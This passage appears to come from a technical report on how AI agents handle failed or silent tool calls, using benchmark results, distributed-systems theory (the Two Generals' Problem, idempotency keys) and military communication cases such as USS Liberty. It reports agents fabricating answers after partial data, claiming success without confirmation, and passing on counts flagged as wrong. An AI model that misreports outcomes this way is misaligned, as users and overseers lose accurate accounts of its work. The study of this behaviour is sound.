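Agents that kept trying fabricated least, which is evidence against the idea that repeated failure leads them to fabricate. But the table doesn't show that retrying makes agents honest. Calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so those runs fall in the top row and raise its fabrication rate. Among runs where the call was refused, a failure the agent can see, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent tried.

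Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of the 609 runs where the fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs were too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps. It would probably have had little effect anyway, because these faults returned the same damaged data each time.

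The study has several limits. None of the four agents used a frontier model. Most of the tasks require an answer, such as a total, rather than an outside action, so they show more about how agents handle incomplete readings than about how they report half-finished writes. Some answers graded as fabrications may be ordinary mistakes, since the grade depends on the final answer, not on the source of the error.

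The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial success is probably too low for agents that received damaged data. It covers all 324 runs in this condition, but only 223 had altered data. The fault occurred in 307 runs and changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row. About 124 runs ended in fabrication. If all of those had altered data, the rate among runs with altered data would be 56%.

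### Visible and silent faults in other tests

Two other benchmarks compare faults that produce an error message with faults that do not. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks from an established benchmark, which simulates systems such as travel booking, share trading and messaging. The visible faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the silent fault, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list missing an item.

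A judge model then read what the agents wrote after the call. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a visible fault, 58.8% with a silent fault and 26.8% with no fault. A silent fault therefore raised the rate by 32 percentage points over trials with no fault, and a visible fault raised it by 64.5, about twice as much. The rates for the three visible faults were within a point of each other, although these faults call for different responses. This suggests that the agents reacted more to the presence of an error message than to what had gone wrong.

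The silent fault barely changed what the agents did to the simulated systems. The systems ended in the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value affects only the agent's report, not the system, when the agent only reads it. A test that scores only the final state would therefore miss the fault's main harm, which is that the user receives wrong information.

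Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which were either visible or silent and either temporary or lasting. An agent recovered if it repeated the call after a temporary fault, found another way round a lasting one, or stopped when no other way existed. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

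| | Temporary fault | Lasting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The average gap between visible and silent faults is 37.15 percentage points. The gap is smaller for lasting faults because the models already did badly when the error was visible.

The silent faults in ToolMaze were meant to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price or a total count of ten beside a list of two items. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only about 6% of tasks with a silent fault, compared with 77% of tasks without any fault. The warning raised its success rate to 27.75% for temporary silent faults and 25.25% for lasting ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 6.75% to 43.25% for temporary faults and from 9% to 34% for lasting ones.

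Panthi and Abdelfattah later tested four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The models completed 10.9% of the tasks without further help, even though their prompt also warned of faults.

RetryRealistic, Kraishan's Loud/Quiet benchmark and ToolMaze agree on the direction of the effect, but their percentages measure different things.

| Benchmark | What it counts | Visible fault | Silent fault |
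|---|---|---|---|
| RetryRealistic, same call | Fabricated answers | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Loud/Quiet | Results treated as a problem | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| ToolMaze, temporary faults | Recoveries | 81.4% | 27.7% |

Woo and colleagues used both Loud/Quiet and ToolMaze, and they also warn that the final-state score of one is not interchangeable with the pass rate of the other. These rows therefore don't show that silent faults are twice as harmful in one benchmark as in another.

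Prompts had mixed results across the benchmarks. In ToolMaze, the warning improved every model's overall score. Kraishan added a line asking two Claude models to check each result, and detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. In RetryRealistic, an instruction not to fabricate helped with other faults but not with partial success. The kind of damage may explain the difference. An agent can see that a count of ten does not match two items if prompted to look, but half of a revenue table may contain no contradiction. The ToolMaze prompt was also more specific, with instructions on what to check and when to stop.

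The two studies also give different impressions of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. Kraishan found that these models mentioned faults 9.3 points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family. In RetryRealistic, DeepSeek-V4, the only reasoning model, fabricated least, and all four agents fabricated more without written reasoning. Kraishan compared different models and counted whether they mentioned a problem, while Kaynar and colleagues switched the reasoning off and graded the answer. Both results can be true, because an agent might avoid a bad value without commenting on it.

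The silent faults in all three benchmarks alter the tool's response, not how much of a write takes effect, so none of the benchmarks measures how often an agent reports complete success after a partial write, such as an update to nine of twelve records. Silent ingestion makes such a report likely when the response looks complete, but this is an inference from tests of how agents read tool responses.

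Dip and colleagues tested newer models. In their main benchmark, an agent must find how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The service returns only a number, and in the faulted runs it silently mishandles the request. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of those runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0%. Seven open models averaged 74.0%. When the service worked, Sol was right 98.6% of the time and Luna 84.7%, so the better of these two models at the task was also wrong more often when the service failed.

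An agent cannot tell from a single number whether the service ignored a condition. To find out, it has to send more queries, for instance to count the records that meet the condition and those that fail it, then check that the two counts sum to the total. The high error rates therefore show that agents rarely make such checks unprompted, not that they overlook evidence in the response.

Some agents reported the number despite evidence against it. In an earlier version of the test, the harness ran the check and warned the open models that the count had failed. They still reported the flagged count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Of the wrong answers that followed a warning, 40% mentioned the warning, which gave those users some reason to doubt the number.

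## Why a missing acknowledgment leaves the outcome unknown

The timeout for Unit 11 left the agent unable to tell a lost message from a lost reply. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that further acknowledgments cannot make both sides certain, even if Unit 11 asks the headquarters to acknowledge its acknowledgment and the headquarters asks for the same in return.

### The Two Generals' Problem

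Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe a problem that they credit to Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*. Two divisions of an army, each led by a general, are camped on two hills with the enemy in the valley between. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

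General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether it arrives, so he waits for a reply. General B sends one, but he knows that A won't move without it, so he has to find out whether it arrived. Each new message confirms that the previous one arrived, but its sender doesn't know whether the new one did.

This shows only that one particular exchange never ends. The proof, slightly rearranged from Halpern and Moses, covers every possible exchange:

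1. Suppose that some exchange works, and take the shortest one, which needs *n* messages.
2. The general who sends message *n* hears nothing more afterwards. He therefore attacks whether or not it arrives.
3. The exchange guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. The other general must therefore attack even if message *n* never reaches him.
4. Message *n* makes no difference, so *n* − 1 messages would be enough. This contradicts the assumption that the exchange was the shortest.
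5. Nor can *n* be zero, because without any message General B doesn't know that there is a plan.

Two generals who never attack do always agree, so the proof concerns only exchanges that can lead to an attack.

The result holds even when every messenger gets through. Halpern and Moses explain that a general's decision depends on both what happened and what he thinks may have happened. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the reply, A knows that B knows it. After the next, B knows that A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack requires every level at once, which Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, and no finite number of messages can produce it.

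The proof rules out certain agreement over a link that may lose any message, but delivery can still be very likely. If each messenger has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others, General A can send three and attack whether or not he hears back. All three fail in 0.1³ = 0.1% of cases, so he attacks alone once in a thousand times. With six messengers, that falls to one in a million. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the generals must be certain before they attack.

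The proof still allows one side to be certain. If Unit 11's acknowledgment arrives, the headquarters knows that the unit has the new route, and only the unit doesn't know whether its reply got through. But no procedure can guarantee that the headquarters will learn that the unit has the route. Dahlin, in lecture notes for a university course on computer systems, applies the same paradox to moving $100 from a bank account to a credit card, where two machines must both make the change or neither.

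### How often an unanswered order has taken effect

A sender that can't be certain may still estimate the odds. Let *q* be the chance that the link loses the request and *p* the chance that it loses the acknowledgment. Assume that the losses are independent, that the unit carries out and acknowledges every order that arrives, and that the sender waits long enough for any reply already on its way. Each order then has one of three outcomes:

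- The link loses the request, with probability *q*. The unit does nothing and the sender hears nothing.
- The request arrives but the link loses the acknowledgment, with probability (1 − *q*)*p*. The unit acts and the sender hears nothing.
- Both arrive, with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

The chance that the unit carried out an unacknowledged order is the probability of the middle outcome divided by the total probability of silence:

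(1 − *q*)*p* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*).

The table applies this to 1,000 orders over three different links.

| Loss outward / on return | Acknowledged | Carried out, no reply | Never arrived | Chance that an unanswered order took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 810 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 5% / 40% | 570 | 380 | 50 | 88% |
| 40% / 5% | 570 | 30 | 400 | 7% |

On the link that loses 5% of orders and 40% of acknowledgments, an agent that reports every timeout as a failure would be wrong about 88% of the unanswered orders. If the losses are reversed, an agent that reports every timeout as a success would be wrong about 93% of them. Both links leave 430 orders in 1,000 unanswered, so an agent can't tell which link it has by counting timeouts. It would need separate loss measurements for each direction, which few agents have.

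A more reliable link makes missing acknowledgments rarer but no easier to interpret. If 1% of messages are lost in each direction, only about 20 in 1,000 orders go unacknowledged, but the chance that any one of these took effect is still 49.7%.

The assumptions matter most when a sender tries several times. Suppose an agent sends five copies of an order over the link with 10% losses each way and hears nothing. The formula gives a 96% chance that at least one copy arrived, because the order fails to get through only if all five copies are lost. But if losses on that link are independent, five silences in a row should happen only about once in 4,000 orders. A broken link or a jammer is a likelier explanation, and then perhaps none of the copies arrived.

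### Sending the order again

If the agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgment, the order will eventually arrive, provided the link works at all. It may also arrive several times. Every copy that reaches the unit takes effect, and after each one the acknowledgment has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting back and stopping the sender. The average number of executions is therefore

1 / (1 − *p*).

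The outward loss *q* doesn't affect the average, because a request that never arrives only has to be sent again. At *p* = 0.4, the unit carries out the order an average of 1.67 times. It does so once in 60% of cases, twice in 24% and three or more times in 16%. If the order is "start an hour later than planned", the average delay is an hour and 40 minutes.

Programmers distinguish three guarantees for such orders. Under *at-most-once* execution, the sender never repeats an order, so nothing happens twice but some orders never arrive. Under *at-least-once*, the sender repeats the order until it gets a reply, and the receiver acts on every copy. Under *effectively-once*, the sender also repeats the order, but the receiver recognises duplicates and discards them. The next table uses the link with losses of 5% and 40%.

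| Guarantee | Never carried out | Carried out once | Carried out more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most once | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| At least once | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Effectively once | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At-most-once execution does quite well here, but the sender gets no reply to 43% of its orders and can't tell which of those are the 5% that were never carried out. The zeros in the "never" column assume that the sender keeps retrying until it gets a reply. If an agent stops after a few unanswered attempts, it still doesn't know the outcome. Effectively-once execution is compatible with the generals' proof because it sets no deadline and doesn't require the receiver to know whether its last reply arrived.

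The usual way to achieve it is an *idempotency key*, a label sent with a request so that the receiver carries out the request at most once. The sender chooses a key, such as `route-change-7-unit-11`, before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. If the key isn't in the receiver's records, the receiver carries out the order and stores the key with the result. If the key is already there, the receiver only returns the stored result. Gray's *The Transactions Concept* gives a similar rule for devices that act on the physical world: they should record what they have done and ignore commands to redo it.

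A key can prevent a duplicate that a check before the retry would miss. In one of Li's tests, an agent's request to post an announcement on LinkedIn timed out, and the agent looked at the recent posts before publishing again. The delayed first request then took effect, so the announcement appeared twice. In another test, the same model attached a key and could safely repeat its request without checking. A key should also protect against a delayed request, as long as the receiver looks up the key when it acts on the request and not just when the request arrives.

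Keys fail in several ways, some of them hard to notice. A service that doesn't support them may accept the extra field and ignore it, much as some research databases ignored misnamed filters. The agent then retries as if the key prevented duplicates. Receivers also delete old keys to save space. If a receiver keeps keys for 24 hours and a unit is out of contact for two days, the receiver treats a retry on the third day as a new order.

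The sender can also defeat the scheme. If the tool's code generates a new key for each call, the receiver treats a retry as a separate order. The same can happen when an agent loses the earlier attempt from its context or restarts after a crash. The sender can also make the opposite mistake and reuse a key for a different order. Suppose an agent builds its keys from the unit's number and the date, and the route changes twice in one day. The receiver treats the second change as a copy of the first, discards it and returns the stored success. The agent then reports that the unit has the latest route, since every response in its history indicates success.

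Even a receiver that follows the rules can crash between acting and storing the key. If it acts first and crashes before storing the key, a retry makes it act again. If it stores the key first, it may later treat an order it never carried out as finished. A database can avoid both problems by saving the key and the change in one atomic transaction, but opening a physical gate can't be part of that transaction, so someone may have to check whether the gate opened.

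Sometimes the sender can avoid the problem by wording the order so that it is safe to repeat, for instance "start at 07:00" instead of "start an hour later than planned". *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives the example of SWALLOW, a data storage system that used the same idea. Each write named the object and its version, which was enough to detect a duplicate.

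### What a positive reply confirms

A reply does not always show whether the action succeeded, because replies can come from different points along the way. The table lists these points in sequence for an order to take the northern road.

| Reply | What it supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by a relay | The relay holds the message | The relay never reaches the unit |
| Delivered | The message is on the unit's equipment | Nobody looks at it |
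| Read | Someone at the unit has opened it | The reader misunderstands it or objects |
| Agreed to | The unit intends to comply | The road is closed, or the unit gets another order |
| Begun | The unit has set off on the new route | It turns back or stops halfway |
| Completed | The unit reports that it has finished | The report is wrong |

The postcondition determines which stage in this list a reply must confirm. A reply that repeats the new route is good evidence if the officer wants every unit to know about it, but only a reply from the last row is enough if every unit must have driven it. Military message systems also have receipts for some of these stages.

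"Accepted" can become "done" through a series of small rewordings. In a variant of the earlier example, the relay returns HTTP status code 202 for the message to Unit 12, meaning it has accepted the request but not finished processing it. The messaging tool treats every code from 200 to 299 as a success and returns `{"status": "success"}`. The agent writes "Unit 12: message sent" in its notes and "All units informed" in its report. An officer then marks Unit 12 on the map as following the northern road. The claim has moved from the first row of the table to at least the fifth, although nobody has heard anything new from Unit 12.

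Saltzer, Reed and Clark explain why better software between the sender and receiver can't supply the missing information. Their *end-to-end argument* is that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. A network can provide part of such a function, which may improve performance, but the applications still have to do the rest.

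Acknowledgments are one of their examples. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message. The packet helped to control congestion, but it was never very useful to applications because it didn't show whether the computer at the other end had acted on the message. A great deal could go wrong between delivery and action, and only the receiving application could report whether it had acted.

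Checks along the way can also create false confidence. A network at MIT checked each packet on every hop from one gateway computer to the next, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the checks did not cover data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one buffer to another, and the data still passed the check on each hop. Over time, this corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

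Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking a file transfer at the receiving end. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back, calculates a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does) and returns the checksum to the sender. The sender declares the transfer complete only if the checksum matches that of the original file. This comparison covers the disks, the network and the software in between, and it would have detected the swapped bytes. An agent that reads back the invoice it has just changed does the same kind of check.

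Someone still has to decide which points count as the ends of the communication. Units 1 to 9 acknowledged from their radio desks. If the purpose is to move the convoy, the end is the driver of the lead vehicle, and the radio desk is only a relay. A sub-agent that reports "done" to a main agent is in a similar position to the radio desk, unless it carried out the action itself and checked the result.

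Even a reply from the right end can be wrong, as when a service returns "completed" after a partial write. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors argues that trust should help decide whether to implement a function end-to-end or locally. An agent should therefore trust "completed" only as much as it trusts the receiver's checks. Only the last row of the table can support a report of "completed", and even that report may be false.

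Earlier acknowledgments are still useful, and Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. An officer who sees the relay's "accepted" knows that the message for Unit 12 got at least as far as the relay, and can start searching for it there. Intermediate receipts also use capacity, which matters on a slow link. SWALLOW omitted separate delivery acknowledgments and halved the number of messages.

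A receiver can also take responsibility for the action when it accepts the message. That works only if the receiver can't fail or refuse, and if the action doesn't depend on what others do. If the twelve units should change route only when all of them can, the headquarters needs a *two-phase commit*, in which it first asks every unit whether it can make the change, then gives the go-ahead only if all say yes. A unit that has said yes and hears nothing more has to wait, because it can't tell whether the headquarters called off the change or the go-ahead got lost.

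Airline booking is another of their examples. In 1984, a human clerk made the reservation and could be relied on to keep trying through crashes and delays until the system confirmed or refused it. The software therefore didn't have to guarantee that an unconfirmed request would survive a crash. If an AI agent replaces the clerk and reports "booked" after a timeout, the system loses the check that its designers had left to the clerk.

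## Messages sent but not received in degraded military communications

The airline clerk of 1984 could keep trying until the system confirmed or refused the booking, but a headquarters may wait hours for a unit's answer and sometimes never get one. *Degraded communications* are military links that are jammed, intermittent, slow or deliberately silent. US military writers often call these conditions DDIL, usually spelled out as "denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited". A radio operator on such a link would consider the timeout for Unit 11 ordinary, though an office worker would treat it as a fault.

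### Why an order may not arrive

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a radio is trying to receive. It interferes with reception, so the sender's radio still works normally. If the jammer is close to Unit 11, the unit cannot hear its orders. If it is close to the headquarters, the unit hears the orders but the headquarters cannot hear the acknowledgments. The headquarters gets no answer in either case, although in the second the unit may already be on the new road.

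An operator at headquarters may hear the interference and suspect that the acknowledgments are the problem, but an agent that receives only "request timed out" has no such clue unless a programmer has set the radio to report its noise level.

In Ukraine, jammers have cut the radio link to small drones so often that both armies now control some of them through optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect. Larger forces rely on radio links that are harder to jam, such as Link 16, which NATO aircraft and ships use to share positions and orders. US forces also call it TADIL J. Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a manual for all four US services, explains that the link divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots of about 8 milliseconds and assigns them to the participants. Each radio also changes frequency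 with every pulse, 77,000 times a second, in a pattern that an outsider can't predict. The pattern uses 51 frequencies, so a jammer that covers only one should hit about 2% of the pulses. To hit more, it has to spread its power over many frequencies.

Link 16 still needs a line of sight, so a ridge or the horizon can cut off a unit even without enemy interference. Its design also makes the loss of one unit less obvious. On the older Link 11, a control station runs the network, and the whole link goes down if that station fails. Link 16 has no such station and keeps working whichever units drop out. This makes the network hard to destroy, but a working network is no evidence that Unit 11 is on it. An agent that checked only whether the link was up could therefore be wrong to report "all units informed." Each unit can broadcast its identity and position over the link, so a missing position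 report would be a better sign of trouble.

Some receivers stay silent on purpose. A ship that transmits gives away its position, so a commander may order *emission control*, under which ships receive messages but send none. A submerged submarine receives orders without answering, through a one-way broadcast at very low radio frequencies, which penetrate some way into sea water. The sender learns nothing from this silence, so in the previous section's loss calculation, the chance that the order arrived stays equal to the chance that the link delivers it, however long the sender waits. A harness that treats 30 seconds without a reply as an error would record every order to a silent ship as failed.

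Many long-distance messages also wait at relay stations, which transmit the most urgent ones first. In 1967 the US system had four grades, from most to least urgent: flash, immediate, priority and routine. A routine message could wait for hours behind more urgent ones even when every machine and operator was working correctly. Each message also carried a routing code that showed where the relay should send it next, and a clerk who misread the code could send the message to another continent.

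### The five messages about USS *Liberty*

USS *Liberty*, a US Navy signals intelligence ship, was in the eastern Mediterranean in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, including Egypt (then officially the United Arab Republic). The US National Security Agency's *Remember the Liberty* reprints part of a May 1971 report on military communications by a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. The subcommittee traced five messages meant to move the ship away from the coast. All times below are Greenwich time, which military messages mark with a Z.

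*Liberty* had already missed one order before anyone sent the first of the five. On 5 June, the commander of the US 6th Fleet told all his ships and aircraft to stay at least 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war. *Liberty*, then under a different command, joined the fleet just after midnight on 7 June. Its orders allowed it as close as 12.5 nautical miles to Egypt and 6.5 to Israel, and the fleet commander did not apply the 100-mile limit to it that day. An agent that had sent the order to every ship in the fleet on 5 June could truthfully have reported that all units were informed, but the same report would have been false a little over a day later, when *Liberty* joined.

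By the afternoon of 7 June, staff in Washington were discussing moving the ship. An NSA chronology records their concern that the nearest ships of the 6th Fleet were 350 to 400 miles away. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, then decided to reposition the ship. The table shows what happened to the copy of each message meant for it.

| Sender and time of message | Order | What happened to the ship's copy | Broadcast to the ship |
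|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, 2230Z on 7 June | Stay 20 nautical miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | An Army station in the Pentagon held it for over 14 hours, then sent it to the Philippines | 2135Z on 8 June |
| Joint Chiefs, 0110Z on 8 June | Stay 100 nautical miles from all the countries at war | The Pentagon station sent it to the Philippines; after a correction it came back to the Pentagon, which sent it to NSA in Maryland, where someone filed it | None recorded |
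| US European Command, 0625Z | Carry out the second order | A relay in Germany lost one copy; the other spent nine hours in further relays | 1646Z |
| US naval headquarters in Europe, 0455Z | Carry out the second order | The message was for the 6th Fleet, and nobody told the ship | None |
| 6th Fleet, 0917Z | Carry out the second order | A relay at Asmara, now in Eritrea, sent it to Greece by mistake | 1525Z |

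Israeli aircraft attacked the ship at 1210Z on 8 June, and torpedo boats followed at 1235Z. The subcommittee counted 34 dead and 75 wounded. None of the five messages had reached the ship. The 6th Fleet's order came closest, arriving at Asmara by 1200Z, ten minutes before the attack. The relay there should have passed it to a nearby Navy station for broadcast.

The first three messages named *Liberty* only as an addressee for information. The action copies went down the chain of command, from the Joint Chiefs to European Command, then to the naval headquarters and then to the 6th Fleet. To bypass European Command, one of the Joint Chiefs' staff telephoned the duty officer at the naval headquarters at 2350Z on 7 June and told him to have the ship moved 100 nautical miles out. His headquarters drafted a message to the fleet but held it until the written order arrived. The duty officer opened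 a teletype conference with the 6th Fleet only after a further telephone call at 0325Z. The fleet acknowledged the order at 0445Z.

The subcommittee's timetable shows what evidence the officers at each headquarters had about the ship, though the subcommittee does not say what they believed. From 0445Z, the naval headquarters had an acknowledgment of its order from the 6th Fleet, but this confirmed only that the fleet knew what the Joint Chiefs wanted. The postcondition was that the ship be 100 nautical miles from the coast, and the fleet had not yet messaged the ship. It did so at 0917Z, four and a half hours later, using the ordinary message system although it had a voice circuit.

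Those hours mattered more than the mistake at Asmara. If the fleet had passed on the order at 0445Z, the ship would have had almost seven and a half hours before the attack. From the closest point to Egypt that its orders allowed, it could have sailed the 87.5 nautical miles to the 100-mile line in that time at about 12 knots. At 0917Z, fewer than three hours were left. Even at 20 knots, the ship would have covered only 58 nautical miles by the time the aircraft came. So even with an instant and accurate delivery receipt for the fifth message, the ship would probably still have been inside the line.

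Sending several messages helped less than expected because they did not travel independently. Both messages from the Joint Chiefs passed through the same Pentagon station, and both went to the Philippines by mistake. The Army relay at Asmara delayed the third and fifth messages, taking more than two and a half hours to pass the third to a Navy station within a mile of it. European Command deliberately sent its message by two routes. One copy was lost at the first relay, but the other reached the 6th Fleet. Both routes still depended on the fleet broadcast to reach the ship.

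The subcommittee's explanations involve misread codes, long queues and too few trained staff, but no enemy jamming. Staff in the Philippines noticed the wrong routing code on the second message and corrected it within an hour, but the Pentagon station then misread the corrected code. Nobody appears to have told the Joint Chiefs that the message had gone astray, and the account mentions no attempt to get an acknowledgment from the ship.

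Later summaries have shortened this chain. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* describes all five messages as orders from Washington for the ship to stay 100 nautical miles away. According to the subcommittee, only two came from Washington, and the first of those would have let the ship go within 15 nautical miles of Israel. The summary also omits the intermediate headquarters, where the order remained for much of the night.

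A warning to Hawaii had gone wrong in a similar way on 7 December 1941. Shortly before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, sent an alert to commanders in the Pacific. The Army's radio link to Honolulu was down that morning, so the message centre in Washington used a commercial telegraph company. The telegram reached the company's Honolulu office at 7:33 local time, 22 minutes before the attack, and was not marked urgent. A messenger delivered it to the Army's headquarters shortly before noon, and the commander saw the decoded text in the afternoon. Officers in Washington had only the message centre's estimate that delivery would take well under an hour.

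### What a receiver can confirm

Military radio procedure distinguishes between receiving a message and agreeing to act on it. "Roger" means the speaker has received the last transmission. "Wilco", short for "will comply", means the speaker has received the order, understands it and will carry it out. If Unit 11 is ordered to change its route and answers "roger", the operator should not log that the unit has agreed to the change. If an agent summarises both words as "confirmed", readers of the summary can't tell whether the unit agreed to comply or only received the order.

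Written messages have similar grades of acknowledgment. The United States and four close allies use a messaging standard called ACP 123, and NATO has a related one, STANAG 4406. Both build on X.400, an international standard for email. The message system can return a delivery report once it has handed the message to the recipient's mail software, or a non-delivery report if it can't. The recipient's side can return a receipt notification after someone has opened the message, or a non-receipt notification if, for instance, the software discarded it unread. In the earlier list of replies to an order, a delivery report supports "delivered" and a receipt notification supports "read".

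The negative reports let an agent identify some failures it otherwise wouldn't know about. But they travel over the same links as the messages, so a missing non-delivery report doesn't show that delivery succeeded. The sender also has to request receipt notifications. If the agent's messaging tool never does, the agent won't receive any and can't conclude anything from their absence.

Another allied standard, ACP 142, is meant for sending one message to many receivers over slow links, including receivers under emission control, which are not allowed to answer. The sender cuts the message into numbered pieces and transmits them to everyone at once. A receiver that is allowed to answer sends back a list of the pieces it missed, and the sender repeats those. For receivers under emission control, the sender repeats the whole message a set number of times without waiting for an answer. These receivers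 acknowledge what they have received once they are allowed to transmit again.

This standard allows an acknowledgment to arrive hours after the message. Until then, the record should show the message as sent but not yet acknowledged, rather than as a success or a failure. Most software that agents use was written for networks where replies arrive in seconds, and it tends to report an error when a reply takes longer.

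### Task states in Lattice

In systems for controlling drones, unlike in mail, the receiver also reports on the work itself. One publicly documented example is Lattice, software from the US defence company Anduril that passes tasks from operators to drones and other equipment. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* uses "agent" for any piece or group of such equipment that can accept tasks. The following paragraphs use "drone" instead, to avoid confusion with language-model agents.

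The drone updates each task's status as it works. An older edition of Anduril's documentation gives the number for each status name. The last column compares the statuses with the stages in the earlier list of replies.

| State | Number | Meaning | Comparable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `STATUS_SENT` | 3 | Lattice has sent the task | None, since the drone has not replied |
| `STATUS_MACHINE_RECEIPT` | 4 | The drone has the task but has not acknowledged it | Delivered |
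| `STATUS_ACK` | 5 | The drone acknowledges the task | Read |
| `STATUS_WILCO` | 6 | The drone intends to carry out the task | Agreed to |
| `STATUS_EXECUTING` | 7 | The drone has started | Begun |
| `STATUS_DONE_OK` | 9 | The drone reports success | Completed |
| `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK` | 10 | The task has ended without success | None |

A machine receipt corresponds to state 4 and "will comply" to state 6. A drone with an empty battery can return a machine receipt, because the receipt shows only that its software has received the data. It should send `STATUS_WILCO` only after checking that it can do the job.

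None of these states means "unknown". If a drone loses contact after it has started its task, its last report was `STATUS_EXECUTING`, and that presumably stays on the operator's screen whether the drone is still flying, has finished or has crashed. Anyone reading the status also has to check how old it is. An agent that doesn't may report that the drone is still working.

Two pages of Anduril's documentation differ on the first state on the list. *Command agents and operate on tasks* gives the initial status of a new task as `STATUS_CREATED`, while the other page has Lattice setting a new task to `STATUS_SENT`. If the second page is right, "sent" may mean only that the task exists. A programmer who wants to know whether a task has left for the drone would need to test what the status means.

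Anduril's Lattice doesn't wait for a drone to acknowledge a task sent over an open connection. Anduril warns that if the connection has dropped without either side noticing, the drone may silently skip the task. The remedy is a heartbeat, a small message that Lattice sends at regular intervals. If one doesn't arrive, the drone can treat the connection as broken and reconnect. Lattice sends heartbeats every 30 seconds by default on one of the two types of connection, but the developer has to switch them on for the other. A heartbeat carries only the time, so it can show that the connection works now but not that an earlier task got through.

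The guide's sample program has a weakness similar to that of the email function that reported "sent" without sending anything. When a task arrives, the program reads its details and reports `STATUS_EXECUTING`. If it doesn't recognise the task type, it writes "Unsupported task type" to a local log and still reports `STATUS_EXECUTING`. An operator would then see a task in progress that the drone could not interpret. The guide tells developers to check each task first and reject those the drone can't do, but they have to add that check to the code themselves.

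A wrong report of success is also hard to take back, because neither of the two final states can be changed. If a drone reports `STATUS_DONE_OK` too early, the task's record stays wrong, and any correction has to be made elsewhere. The other final state, `STATUS_DONE_NOT_OK`, covers tasks that the drone rejected, that an operator cancelled or that failed halfway. An error code separates the three, but the state alone doesn't show how much of the task the drone had done.

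A request to cancel a task can also leave the outcome unknown. If Lattice hasn't sent the task to the drone yet, it cancels the task immediately, and an agent that reported "task cancelled" would be right. Otherwise, Lattice forwards the request to the drone, which decides whether to stop, so an agent that made the same report after only requesting the cancellation would be guessing.

A language-model agent connected to Lattice would probably create tasks through a function like the one in Anduril's guide for operators. That function prints "Task created successfully" when Lattice returns a task number, which confirms only that Lattice has a record of the task. If an error occurs, the function prints it and returns an empty value. A timeout would probably be handled the same way, even if Lattice had created the task and only the reply was lost. The function attaches no idempotency key, so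 an agent that called it again could send the drone two tasks.

### Acknowledgments in MAVLink

MAVLink is an open protocol, widely used on small drones, for messages between a drone and its ground station. Its *Command Protocol* describes "guaranteed delivery" of commands. The ground station sends a command and expects an acknowledgment with a result code. If none arrives, it resends the command. After a certain number of attempts it stops, and the outcome remains unknown despite the guarantee.

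The most common result code is `MAV_RESULT_ACCEPTED`. MAVLink specifies that it means the command is valid and the drone will try to carry it out, not that the drone has finished. PX4, an open-source autopilot, defines the same code differently. Its *VehicleCommandAck (UORB message)*, which describes version 1.14 of an internal message modelled on MAVLink's, explains the code, numbered 0, with the words "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". The difference hardly matters when the command is to switch on a light. But if the command is to fly to a point two kilometres away, a tool whose programmer had relied on PX4's comment would tell the agent that the drone had arrived when it had only accepted the command.

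MAVLink uses `MAV_RESULT_ACCEPTED` in two senses. For most commands, it is the drone's first reply and means that the drone will try to carry out the command. If a command takes a long time, the drone first replies `MAV_RESULT_IN_PROGRESS`, with a percentage if it has one, and then sends `MAV_RESULT_ACCEPTED` when it finishes successfully. A ground station that misses the progress messages can distinguish the two meanings only with information about how that drone implements that command.

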